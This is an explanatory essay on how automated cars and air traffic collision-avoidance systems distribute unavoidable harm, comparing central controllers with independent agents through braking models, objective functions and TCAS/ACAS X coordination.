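# Central Coordination or Independent Agents When Automated Systems Must Distribute Unavoidable Harm

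## Unavoidable harm, and what can be central or independent

Automated systems steer some cars, help sequence aircraft and balance power grids. They usually work to prevent harm, but sometimes harm is unavoidable and the system must decide who bears it. One controller can decide for a whole fleet or network, each machine can decide for itself, or the two can share the decision. Most writing on the subject concerns crashes in which a self-driving car must distribute unavoidable harm, as Hölzer observes in *Enter Technico* (2025), a review of a book on such dilemmas. Air traffic managers also distribute delays every day, and grid operators distribute power cuts when supply runs short, though people rarely call these decisions dilemmas.

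*Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) analyses three automated vehicles driving in a line when something appears on the road. The first and last cars brake as hard as they can, and only the middle car has a choice. If it brakes too gently, it hits the car in front, and if it brakes too hard, the car behind hits it. When the gaps are short enough, no amount of braking avoids both collisions.

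Forty aircraft are due to land at an airport at even intervals over one hour, but fog has limited the runway to one landing every two minutes, so some of them will be late.

Suppose a power grid loses a tenth of its supply on a cold evening and has no spare plant to start. Consumption must fall by a tenth almost at once, or the whole grid may collapse. The operator uses load shedding, deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the grid running.

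### What makes a harm unavoidable

Unavoidable harm is harm that some party will suffer whatever the system does. The system can choose only how large the harm is and who bears it, and how much choice it has varies a good deal. On the runway, it can hardly change the total delay. If the aircraft land in the order they were due, the last one is nineteen and a half minutes late and the delays add up to 390 minutes. If the system holds the fifth aircraft until the end, that aircraft waits 72 minutes, the thirty-five behind it each land two minutes sooner, and the total is still 390. Similarly, the grid can leave one customer in ten without power all day, or cut off every customer in turn for about two hours and twenty-four minutes. The middle car, by contrast, can change both how bad the crashes are and who is in them.

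Whether harm will occur "whatever the system does" depends on when the system can start to act. *LAST-V2X* (2026) studied safety systems that depend on V2X, meaning radio messages between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment. In its simulations, a lead car braked hard out of radio range of the third car, with the second car blocking the view. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the leader, and none of ten runs ended in a crash. Without the relay, the third car couldn't react until the danger was in view. It braked after 3.52 seconds and crashed in seven of ten runs. Ten simulated runs are few, but the direction of the effect is hardly surprising, and *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) supports it. In that study, radio-triggered braking two seconds before impact prevented every simulated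 crash at crossings with a blocked view. So a harm that is unavoidable now can have been avoidable two seconds ago, and calling it unavoidable doesn't excuse whoever failed to act in time.

Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on whose actions are considered. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) compared several braking programs for a car about to hit a cyclist. One treated the crash as unavoidable only when neither the car nor the cyclist could still get out of the way. Another ignored what the cyclist might do, which leads a program to classify a crash as unavoidable sooner. A third steered away when braking could not prevent the crash, and braked to reduce the impact speed when steering could not prevent it either.

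Risk differs from unavoidable harm. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, define it as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. As long as some action leaves a real chance that nobody gets hurt, the system faces a risk that it might still remove. The boundary is not always clear, though. In one of their simulations, braking at full force on receipt of the warning gave a 1.8% chance of no accident. A cooperative plan gave no such chance, but it kept total harm under a modest limit 88.7% of the time, against 1.8% for full braking. On a strict reading the harm was avoidable. The researchers think it unreasonable to prefer full braking for such a small chance, and they seem right. For practical purposes, "unavoidable" has to include harm that has only a very small chance of being avoided, and someone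 has to set that threshold.

Harm caused by a fault is different again. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. It separates scenarios in which a component fails from "critical" ones, which involve rare conditions, bad weather or lost communication. Guidance for newer UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also separates critical situations from failures. If a brake line bursts and the car hits a wall, the remedy is a better brake line. But a fault in one place can leave unavoidable harm in another. The power plant may have tripped because of a faulty valve, but its customers are still a tenth short of power, and the operator has to choose whom to cut off.

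### Harms that do not add up, and the formulas that add them

The cases involve death, injury, lateness and hours without power, which have no common unit. Even within one kind of harm, a plain sum can mislead. Seventy minutes of delay is an annoyance when spread evenly over thirty-five flights, but causes missed connections when it all falls on one. An hour without electricity is a nuisance in most homes but an emergency in a home with a ventilator, even though both homes may lose the same number of kilowatt-hours.

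A computer that has to choose needs a number anyway. An objective function is the formula that scores outcomes and that an optimizer tries to make as good as possible. Sidorenko and colleagues' 2023 formula for the three cars is

H = W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ + W₃H₃

where each H is the harm to one car and each W is a weight for that car's importance. In a collision between two cars, the harm to one of them is the speed at which they close on each other, multiplied by the other car's share of their combined mass, so the lighter car comes off worse. If every W equals 1, the formula measures total harm. Set two of them to zero and only one car counts. The authors leave the choice of weights to others.

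Much of the ethical choice therefore depends on the weights, which the engineering leaves unspecified. Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024) quotes Sidorenko describing cars with different numbers of passengers that cooperate to "save the most people". But the harm terms themselves don't include passenger numbers, which enter the calculation only if somebody uses them to set the weights.

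Details that look technical can also change who gets hit. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, use nearly the same formula but square the closing speed, which tracks the energy of the crash. Suppose the middle car can bring about either two collisions at 5 metres per second or one at 8. The mass shares of the two cars in a collision add up to one, so with equal weights the 2023 formula gives 10 for the pair and 8 for the single crash, and the car would choose the single crash. The squared version gives 50 and 64, so the car would choose the pair. Wang and colleagues also add a penalty for jerky braking to the same sum, although the two terms have different physical units. Control engineers do this routinely, and it is harmless enough when the second term is smoothness, but adding together a broken leg and a cancelled flight would need more justification.

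An alternative to summing harms is a max-min rule, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. On the runway, this rule would minimize the longest delay instead of the total delay, so it would reject the plan that holds one aircraft for 72 minutes. Any formula also covers only the parties someone included in it. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimize the number of crashes might shift danger from people inside cars to people outside them, even as the total falls.

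### Four things that can be central

"Centralized" can describe who holds the information, who writes the rule, who decides in the moment, or who carries out the decision. A fully central controller is a single decision maker that sets the actions of many machines using information about all of them. An independent agent is a machine that chooses its own action from what it senses or is told, without waiting for an order. Many real systems are central in one respect and independent in another.

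*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020), a survey of ways to keep automated cars out of each other's way, uses "centralised" to describe only where decisions are made. A traffic light is centralized in this sense, even if the cameras and computers behind it are scattered across a city. With a give-way-to-the-right rule, there is no controller at the junction, and each driver applies the rule alone. But the rule itself is as central as the traffic light, because one authority wrote it for every driver in the country.

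Automated cars are moving toward the same arrangement. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which set common safety requirements, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer can impose common rules on a smaller scale by loading one objective function into a million cars. Each car then decides on its own, but in the same way as the others.

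Machines can also share information without giving orders. *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in the EU-funded FAME project's dictionary of connected driving, summarises the weakest form of cooperation as "Here I am, and here is what I see." For example, a roadside device might report that a pedestrian is approaching a crossing, and a nearby car may use or ignore the message. In agreement-seeking cooperation, which the glossary of Connected Automated Driving (2024) describes as "Let's do this together", machines exchange messages to influence each other's plans. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) describes the only form in which the receiver does as directed, for instance on instructions from a fleet's operations centre or a transport authority.

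Experts disagree about how much cooperation a car needs. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the main engineering body for vehicle standards, avoids suggesting that automated driving requires cooperation to be safe. The subtitle of *Ethical V2X* calls cooperative driving "the only ethical path" to safety among several vehicles. The two positions are closer than they look, because a car can keep a safe distance using only its own sensors but cannot pick the least harmful way for three cars to collide without knowing how hard the other two can brake. It must get that information from elsewhere, but this argument doesn't require a central controller.

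The three opening cases fall out like this:

| | Three cars | Runway | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | Each car, plus what the others send by radio | A traffic management centre; each aircraft also detects others nearby | A control room; local devices measure only their own spot |
| Who writes the rule | Designers and regulators, in advance | Aviation authorities, in advance | Grid operators and regulators, in advance |
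| Who decides in the moment | The middle car | The centre for delays; the aircraft's own system if a collision threatens | Local devices in the first seconds; the control room after that |
| Who carries it out | Each car's brakes | Pilots | Switches across the network |
| Time available | Fractions of a second | Hours for delays; seconds for a threatened collision | Seconds at first, then hours or days |

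In every column, the rule comes from a central source, and scattered machines or people carry it out. The columns differ in who knows what and who decides in the moment.

The runway and the grid are hybrid systems: a centre plans ahead, and each machine may act alone when time runs short. An aircraft's collision avoidance system can give its pilots a climb or descend order, known as a resolution advisory, without asking anyone on the ground. Relays on the grid can cut demand by themselves when they detect a shortage. Road engineers have proposed hybrids as well. Mariani and colleagues describe a junction where a central manager assigns each car a time to cross while the cars handle collision avoidance and decide whether to go in the time given. (Wang and colleagues call their braking program "hybrid" too, but they mean a mixture of two algorithms inside one car.)

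A hybrid runs into trouble when some machines follow the plan and others do not. Sidorenko and colleagues show that this can happen even with three cars that have no centre and coordinate through a schedule agreed in advance. If the warning reaches the middle car in time but the last car late, the middle car brakes gently, as planned, in front of a car that has not yet begun to brake. If it reaches the last car in time but the middle car late, the last car waits until its scheduled moment to brake, while the middle car abandons the schedule and brakes at full force. They therefore require that a cooperative plan carry no more expected harm than if the cars simply braked when warned, taking lost messages into account.

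### How much time there is

In the first numerical example in *Ethical V2X*, the last car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind the middle car, and starts to brake 0.8 seconds after the leader. It covers 16 metres in that delay, which leaves little time to consult a distant computer and none to consult a person. The 2022 European regulation made a similar distinction, putting steering corrections and emergency braking on a scale of milliseconds and lane choice on a scale of seconds, although the European Commission has since amended the regulation. The 2022 text also let a remote operator request a safe stop but forbade the operator to drive the car.

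Runway delays develop slowly by comparison. Forecasters can often predict fog, and a centre can hold aircraft at their departure airports hours before they would have joined a queue in the air. The time available to act shrinks to seconds only if two aircraft come too close.

A single power shortage can require both fast and slow decisions. When a grid loses a tenth of its supply, the remaining generators start to slow within seconds, and automatic devices have to act before any operator has read the alarm. If the shortage persists, operators may spend the following hours or days deciding which districts to cut off next, with time to make phone calls and hear complaints.

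Short deadlines therefore restrict where the decision in the moment can be made, but not where the rule behind it can be set. A society can debate for years how a car should brake when it has half a second to act. One of the new UN regulations on automated driving, for example, counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026), while the cars it covers will apply their programming within seconds.

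The question of whether a central controller or independent machines should distribute the harm combines two questions. The first is where the system makes its decision, which can be in a centre, in each machine, or in some of each. The second is what the decision aims at, such as the smallest total harm, the best outcome for the worst-off, or the protection of one's own passengers. Answering one doesn't settle the other. The middle car can make its own decision whether it aims to minimize its own harm or the harm to all three cars, and only the weights it uses will differ. Similarly, the same runway controller can spread 390 minutes of delay in small amounts across many flights or put 72 of those minutes on one flight.

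## The gain from coordination: cars that cannot all avoid a crash

The middle car in the three-car model chooses only how hard to brake, but in some situations that is enough to save all three. In the first example from Sidorenko and colleagues (2023), cars 1 and 3 travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and car 2 travels between them at 18. Car 2 is 12 metres behind car 1, and car 3 is 10 metres behind car 2. Car 1 brakes for an obstacle at 6 m/s², losing 6 metres per second of speed every second. Car 2 starts to brake half a second later and can brake at up to 7 m/s². Car 3 starts after 0.8 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

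A car moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes come on. Positions here are measured from where car 2 is when car 1 starts braking, and they leave out the lengths of the cars, which cancel out. Car 1 starts at 12 metres and needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it stops at 45.3. Car 3 starts at minus 10, rolls for 16 metres, brakes over another 33.3 and stops at 39.3. Car 2 therefore has to stop between 39.3 and 45.3 metres. It rolls for 9 metres and then needs 162/a metres to stop, so any braking rate between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s² avoids every crash.

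Full braking falls outside that range. At 7 m/s², car 2 would stop at 32.1 metres, about seven metres short of the point it must reach for car 3 to avoid hitting it. Car 3 would run into it at a closing speed of about 5.7 metres per second. An emergency braking system that reacts only to the car ahead would brake fully, so the cars would have an avoidable crash even though each had done the obviously cautious thing.

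### When no braking is safe

In the second example, the gaps shrink to 5 and 7 metres and everything else stays the same. Car 1 now stops at 38.3 metres, but car 3 would need until 42.3 metres to stop, four metres past car 1's stopping point, with car 2 between them. Car 2 would have to brake at 5.52 m/s² or more to avoid hitting car 1, but at 4.86 m/s² or less to avoid being hit by car 3, so a crash is certain.

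Sidorenko and colleagues compare the possible crashes with their formula based on mass and closing speed. For car 1 in a collision with car 2,

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × Δv

where the m's are the masses and Δv is the closing speed just before impact. If a one-tonne car and a three-tonne van meet at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the car's harm is 6 and the van's is 2. The model then works out how fast the cars move after the first impact, assuming that they bounce apart a little, and checks whether a second impact follows. Four outcomes are possible:

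| Car 2's braking (m/s²) | What happens | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.14 | Car 2 hits car 1 | Car 3 |
| 4.14 to 5.01 | Car 2 hits car 1, then car 3 hits car 2 | Nobody |
| 5.01 to 6.62 | Car 3 hits car 2, then car 2 hits car 1 | Nobody |
| Above 6.62 | Car 3 hits car 2 | Car 1 |

(The authors write that car 1 escapes if car 2 brakes at "less than" 6.62. This must be a slip, because by their own account of the collisions car 2 hits car 1 at every rate up to 6.62.)

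Car 2 crashes however it brakes. A compromise is a bad idea because braking anywhere in the middle of the range causes two crashes instead of one. In the model, if car 2 brakes at 4.1 metres per second squared, the low end of the range, it hits car 1 at a closing speed of about 4.6 metres per second. If it brakes fully, car 3 hits it at about 5.2 metres per second. With equal weights, these speeds are also the total harms, so gentle braking does slightly less harm. Whether car 2 may put the crash on car 1 for the sake of that difference is a moral question that the calculation doesn't answer.

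At a braking rate of 5.01 m/s², the order of the two impacts flips and the total harm jumps. No real car controls its braking to a hundredth of a m/s², so a usable program would have to stay well away from such values. Sidorenko and colleagues leave the design of that program to later work.

Car 2 makes the whole decision alone, without a central controller, but it needs data from the other two cars. Their masses, types, braking capacities and importance weights hardly change, so the cars can send these in occasional messages. Speeds and gaps must come in the frequent status messages that connected cars already broadcast. Car 2 also needs the times when car 1 started braking and when car 3 will start.

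### Waiting for the warning

Car 3's braking time is the hardest of these to determine, because radio messages get lost. The 2023 solution is to agree in advance on a waiting time long enough for the warning to arrive with 99% probability. Car 1 repeats its warning every 100 milliseconds. With the loss rates that Sidorenko and colleagues assume, car 2 should wait about 140 milliseconds and car 3 about 160. For car 3, if each attempt fails 6% of the time, it takes 1.64 attempts to reduce the chance that they all fail to 1%. Since a car can only send whole messages, both waits should be rounded up to 200 milliseconds.

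These waits are much shorter than the delays of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds in the examples. If the cars in the second example, where a crash was certain, started braking after 140 and 160 milliseconds instead, car 3 would stop almost 13 metres sooner and car 2 would again have a safe braking range, from about 4.5 to 6.0 m/s². So the crash was certain only for cars that react slowly. The model ignores the time real brakes take to build up pressure, so the real gain would be smaller. A quick warning also isn't enough, because car 3 would still hit car 2 if car 2 braked at 7 m/s².

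In their 2024 follow-up, Sidorenko and colleagues asked whether waiting to brake helps when warnings may arrive late or never. They compared ordinary braking, at full force as soon as a warning arrives, with the cooperative schedule, in which car 2 brakes more gently at an agreed time. In one scenario, cooperation cut the expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raised the chance of no crash from 15% to 94%. The cars in that scenario had agreed to act on the first warning. If each follower had a 3% chance of missing it, the basic loss rate in the 2023 paper, both would receive it 94% of the time. This suggests nearly all the remaining risk came from radio failures.

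In an easier scenario with longer gaps, ordinary braking already avoided a crash more than 80% of the time, and with cooperation any braking rate between 3.9 and 6.8 m/s² raised that to 100%. In the hardest scenario, where only full braking gave a 1.8% chance of avoiding a crash, cooperation could make the crashes milder but could not prevent them.

The three situations in the follow-up were chosen to illustrate a method, so these figures don't predict how many crashes cooperation would prevent on real roads. The simulations also give each link a fixed chance of losing a message, however far apart the cars are. The authors describe the research as being in its infancy.

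### What information adds

This gain could have three different causes: the cars share information, they might share an aim, and somebody might give them orders.

In the first example, the gain from coordination comes entirely from information. Car 2 is involved in every possible crash, so it would choose a rate between 4.46 and 5.34 even if it were programmed to minimize only its own harm, as long as it had information about what car 3 was about to do.

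Newer simulations also find large gains from messages between cars. *CADET* (2026) tested a car following another that brakes in an emergency. In one version, a model in a distant data centre analysed the follower's camera images. In the other, the leader sent a braking message directly to the follower, with a radio delay of 20 to 50 milliseconds. At 40 and 60 miles per hour, the camera-only follower was within 10 metres of the leader before it braked, while the follower that received the direct message stayed more than 12 metres away and never crashed.

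*CoSel* (2026) covers busier traffic. Its simulated cars exchange messages about what they detect, what they plan and which car goes first where their paths cross. Of 175 cars in one set of tests, 21 collided with another vehicle when they did not use these messages and 8 when they did. The estimated reduction is uncertain, ranging from about 1 to 14 cars per hundred. Because the messages include the order of passage, the comparison can't show how much of the reduction comes from sharing information alone.

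The benefit of coordination can disappear if only one car has a radio. In *LAST-V2X*, two cars on crossing paths passed 12.7 metres apart when both had radios, and the later one gave way in all ten runs. When only one car had a radio, they came within 5.6 metres and touched in two of ten runs, the same as when neither had one.

### What a shared aim adds

In the second example, a selfish car 2 behaves no worse than one that serves all three cars, provided the cars have the same mass and count equally. Car 2 takes half the harm in every collision, so minimizing its own harm also minimizes the total. If the cars differ in mass or in how much they count, the two aims can favor different actions.

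A shared aim matters more when one car can spare another by taking some harm itself. Suppose cars A and B are driving side by side when a fallen load blocks A's lane, too close for A to stop. If B stays in its lane, A hits the load for a harm of 8 and B is unharmed. If B moves over, it scrapes the barrier for a harm of 2 and A passes through the space unharmed. Even if B has all this information, it stays in its lane if it protects only its own passengers.

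The price of anarchy is the total harm when each machine protects its own, divided by the least possible total. Here it is 8/2 = 4, so self-protection produces four times as much harm as necessary. (If there are several outcomes in which no machine can do better by changing course alone, the convention is to use the worst.) In the second three-car example, with equal masses and weights, the ratio is 1 because the selfish choice is also the best one. The ratio is undefined when the least possible total is zero, so it suits unavoidable harm better than ordinary accidents. It also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Coordination raises B's harm from 0 to 2, and B's owner may well prefer a car that stays in its lane.

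B would choose differently if its objective function counted harm to A as much as harm to B. More information wouldn't change its choice, and an order isn't necessary.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured something close to this in 683 simulated traffic scenes, without any radio communication. Their automated car planned its path to minimize its own risk, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Compared with minimizing only the car's own risk, minimizing the average lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimizing only the risk to others did worst overall, because it raised the car's own risk so much.

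That is a decent gain from changing one formula, but the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how well those road users could predict what the car would do. They measured risk in ordinary merging and turning, where most of the possible harm never happens. When a crash is certain, the sacrifice could be much larger than 8%.

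### What orders add

So far nobody has needed a central controller. *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (Wartnaby and Bellan, 2019) examines how well cars that can steer as well as brake could avoid collisions without one. Each car broadcasts a planned path, which is the safest available given the other cars' current plans, and a desired path, which it would take if the other cooperating cars made way.

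In the basic case, two cars are driving side by side at 15 metres per second, and a stopped car blocks one of their lanes 22 metres ahead. The car in the blocked lane can't swerve because its neighbour is in the way, so it plans to brake and transmits the swerve as its desired path. At the next update the neighbour, which has only a weak preference for the centre of its lane, moves over to avoid that path. The first car receives the neighbour's new plan and makes the swerve its actual plan. This exchange needs no leader, vote or permission. If a third car leaves the neighbour no room to move over, the first car keeps braking.

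Each car also broadcasts how much it needs others to make way, calculated as one minus the ratio of its desired path's penalty to its planned path's penalty. If a car's planned path has a penalty of 80, and the path it could take if others made way has a penalty of 8, it sends 0.9, and its neighbours give that path almost full weight. If no path is free of collisions, each car picks the path with the least severe collision it can find. In the hardest reported success, five cars travelling at 8 metres per second got past an obstruction without touching. The program needed about a tenth of a second of computing for each vehicle considered, which is far too slow for a real road, but Wartnaby and Bellan only wanted to show that the principle works.

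They also found a case in which it fails. Two cars are travelling at the same speed with a single free lane between them, and each has an obstacle ahead. Both plan to move into the free lane. When they receive each other's plans, both decide to brake instead. When each learns that the other is braking, the lane looks free, and both plan to take it again. Exchanging more information only continues the cycle. A shared aim would not end it either, because "you first" and "me first" are equally good for the pair, so the cars need some way to break the tie.

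The cars lacked a common way to choose between equally good plans. A central controller could supply one with a single message, but so could a rule that every car has in advance, such as that the car in the slow lane brakes. Wartnaby and Bellan suggest such a rule, as well as a little randomness combined with a tendency to stick to the previous plan. The problem also disappeared when they placed one car five metres ahead of the other, although they warn that smaller differences may not be enough.

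The case for a central controller is stronger when a good plan requires several cars to change course together. Meng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *A Universal Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Approach in Structured Roads*, compared a single calculation for all cars with a method in which each car improves its own route in turn until none can gain much more. The single calculation becomes much slower as cars are added. The turn-by-turn method is faster, but whether it finds a safe plan can depend on the order of turns. In one of the paper's examples, a fast car comes up behind two slower ones that block both lanes. The fast car has no safe route if it plans while the other two keep their routes, but it can drive straight on if one of the slow cars plans first and moves over.

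Meng and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that "no player needs to sacrifice for the overall cost", and for everyday lane changes it probably is. In the example of A and B, however, the same property would leave B in its lane and A in the wreckage. A controller that minimizes total harm would order B to move, but only because its formula counts both cars. If the formula protected only B's passengers, the controller would leave B where it is.

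A central unit can also help cars without steering them. In *Mode 0* (2026), a roadside unit only advises cars on how to share the radio channel. When a fifth of the simulated vehicles ignored its advice, 96.9% of safety messages still arrived. After the unit failed, delivery fell to 91.6% and later to about 89%, roughly what cars achieve under the standard scheme without any unit. These few percentage points matter because, in the three-car model, the chance of losing a warning determines how long every car has to wait.

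### What the models leave out

Cars 1, 2 and 3 can only brake. Real cars can also steer, which helps a lot even when a car acts alone. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained a simulated car to brake and swerve when a collision was at most 1.5 seconds away. They assumed that nobody else could react, and reported up to 60% fewer collisions with pedestrians and car occupants than with braking in a straight line. A program they trained on estimates of injury did better than one that only counted the people involved.

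Steering also involves people who would otherwise have had no part in the crash. Wartnaby and Bellan switched off the penalty for collisions in their opening demonstration, because otherwise a car might have side-swiped its neighbour "gently" rather than hit the obstacle.

Harm to pedestrians needs a different formula from the one in the three-car model, where doubling the closing speed doubles the harm. Porav and Newman use a common estimate of a pedestrian's risk of death, 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. The risk is about 1.5% at 30 km/h and 18% at 60, so doubling the speed makes death twelve times as likely. An objective function designed for collisions between cars would badly underrate this danger. Pedestrians also don't broadcast their plans, which affects the results. In a deliberately difficult set of tests, *CoSel*'s cars still crashed in 17 scenes,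 and in 13 of them they hit a pedestrian.

Human drivers break the assumptions in another way. In the first example, if the driver of car 3 is a person who takes a second and a half to react, the car stops at 53.3 metres, eight metres beyond car 1, which leaves no safe range. Human drivers also can't know that car 2 will brake gently. *LAST-V2X* gives an idea of the effect of one unconnected car. In its test with three cars in a line, removing the middle car's V2X equipment raised the last car's crashes from seven runs in ten to nine in ten.

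*Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* requires maximum braking whenever a car finds no safe path, partly because people outside the system can then predict what the car will do and may be able to protect themselves. I think this rule conflicts less than it seems to with the three-car result, where maximum braking caused the crash. Hard braking is a sensible default around people who have no other way of knowing what the car will do. The gentler rate is worth choosing only when car 2 has reliable data about the car behind.

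False data may be the most serious omission. Suppose car 3 in the first example reports that it can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 5. It will stop at 46 metres, past the point where car 1 comes to rest, so a crash is unavoidable. Relying on the false report, car 2 brakes at 5 m/s² to avoid any crash, and stops at 41.4 metres with car 3 still moving towards it. *LAST-V2X* found the same weakness in a wider set of tests. Safety programs mostly coped with missing or late messages, because they could detect that the data was old and respond cautiously. Messages that were recent but wrong were more likely to change what a car did. Schemes that rely on self-reported need, such as Wartnaby and Bellan's, also create an incentive to send false data, since a car that exaggerates its danger gets more room.

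### How many cars can take part

This coordination requires cars with radios that can communicate with other vehicles, and most cars have none. Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) write in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* that there is still "no massive scale deployment" of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today put the European total at 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units. Volkswagen has built about 2.3 million such vehicles, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, so it seems to account for most of them.

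China has more roadside equipment, with over 11,000 units by early 2026, according to 范 (2026), *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a Chinese newspaper report on whether cellular V2X will become compulsory. In the first half of 2026, carmakers there delivered 344,000 passenger cars with cellular V2X as standard, or 4.03% of the market. Even if 4% of all cars on the road had it, the chance that three cars in a row all had it would be only about 1 in 15,000, assuming that cars mix at random. For that chance to reach 50%, nearly 80% of cars would need it.

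Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) equipment is likely to become widespread soon only if governments require it. A manager at a Chinese V2X supplier told a newspaper that some carmakers think a large screen is a better selling point. A draft Chinese standard would require the equipment in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. India plans to require it in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028.

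A car needs more than a radio to do what car 2 does. Boban and colleagues explain that the industry has so far concentrated on messages that report a car's own position and movement. Work on messages for coordinating manoeuvres, which also carry a car's intentions, is more recent, and road users who aren't connected can't take part in that coordination. As a remedy, they prefer having cars and roadside units share what their sensors detect, so that one equipped car can report a cyclist or an old van to the others. In one simulation they cite, this let cars detect every object up to 250 metres away. Sensor sharing would give car 2 the position and speed of an unconnected car close behind, but not how hard that car could brake or when its driver would react.

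## Priority between the centre and the machine: air traffic

Few cars can tell each other what they are about to do, but large airliners have been able to since the early 1990s. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, that the United States has required the equipment on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. Unlike the three cars, airliners also have a controller on the ground who watches all of them. Aviation has therefore had to decide which instructions a pilot should follow when the controller and the onboard equipment give conflicting ones.

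A mid-air collision usually destroys both aircraft, so there is little dispute over who should bear the harm. This makes air traffic a fairly clean test of whether decisions should be made centrally or on board each aircraft.

### From hours ahead to the last seconds

Flow managers plan hours ahead, estimating how many aircraft an airport or a stretch of airspace can take and rationing arrival slots when airlines want more than that. Closer to landing, some centres use time-based metering, in which a computer schedules when each aircraft should reach a given point.

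Controllers then keep the aircraft apart, minute by minute. Around Washington's Reagan National Airport, for example, they normally have to keep an airliner and a helicopter at least a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. They can also make a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft responsible for keeping clear of it. Controllers call this visual separation, and it has no minimum distance.

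The last layer is the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their identity and height. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time left, which engineers call tau. Two airliners 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 30 seconds.

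As tau falls, the pilots first get a traffic advisory, which only warns them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. This advisory comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach at cruising height and about 15 seconds before at low altitude.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

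An order to climb is useless if the other aircraft climbs too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its booklet on TCAS II how the equipment on the two aircraft avoids this.

Suppose a northbound and a southbound airliner are converging at the same height, and the northbound computer detects the threat first, since the two rarely do so at exactly the same moment. It has received no message from the other aircraft, so it compares a climb with a descent and selects the one that should leave more vertical space, in this case a climb. It then sends the southbound aircraft a message that rules out any upward advisory. When the southbound computer detects the threat a moment later, it finds this message and selects a descent. It sends back a message that rules out any downward advisory, and both aircraft repeat their messages every second until the advisories end.

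The messages settle only the direction. Each computer works out for itself how fast its own aircraft must climb or descend, and normally selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

Occasionally both computers detect the threat at the same moment and both select a climb. The aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number unique to each aircraft, then reverses its choice. Wartnaby and Bellan's two cars needed a tie-break of this kind. The address does not depend on the size of the aircraft or how many people are aboard. Countries receive addresses in blocks, so in a tie between an American and a German airliner, the American one always reverses. Climbing is seldom much worse than descending, so nobody has much reason to object.

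The first choice can also be wrong if one aircraft does something unexpected. Since version 7.0 of the software, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its advisory, and the other then reverses too. They can do this only once for a change in their relative positions, which stops them from switching back and forth.

### How ACAS X weighs an alert against a collision

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and patched after accidents and near misses. In its successor family, ACAS X, engineers instead write an objective function and let a computer work out the rules. They assign a very high cost to a near collision and much smaller costs to giving an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. They also build a model of how two aircraft are likely to move from one second to the next. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using this equation:

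Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, made up of the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time left and any advisory already in force. Each possible advisory, including none, is written a, and C is its immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation one second later will be s′, and the sum runs over every possible s′. Q is the expected total cost of giving advisory a now and the best advisories afterwards.

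Engineers do this calculation once, before any flight, and store the results in a table that every equipped aircraft carries. In the air, the onboard computer's measurements contain errors, so it looks up the penalty for every advisory in each situation the aircraft might be in. It then averages each advisory's penalties, weighted by how likely each situation is, and issues the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

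Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 50. If staying silent leaves a 0.2% chance of a near collision, the expected penalty for silence is 20, so the equipment gives no alert. If the chance rises to 1%, the expected penalty for silence is 100, while an alert that cuts the chance to 0.1% has an expected penalty of 60, so the pilots get the alert. These numbers are made up for illustration, but standard-setters choose the real penalties for every aircraft, and so decide how much danger a crew must be in before the equipment interrupts them.

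The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa for large airliners, ACAS Xr for helicopters, which is still in development, and ACAS Xo, which adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts when, for example, aircraft approach parallel runways. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, added ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo to its standards in November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*.

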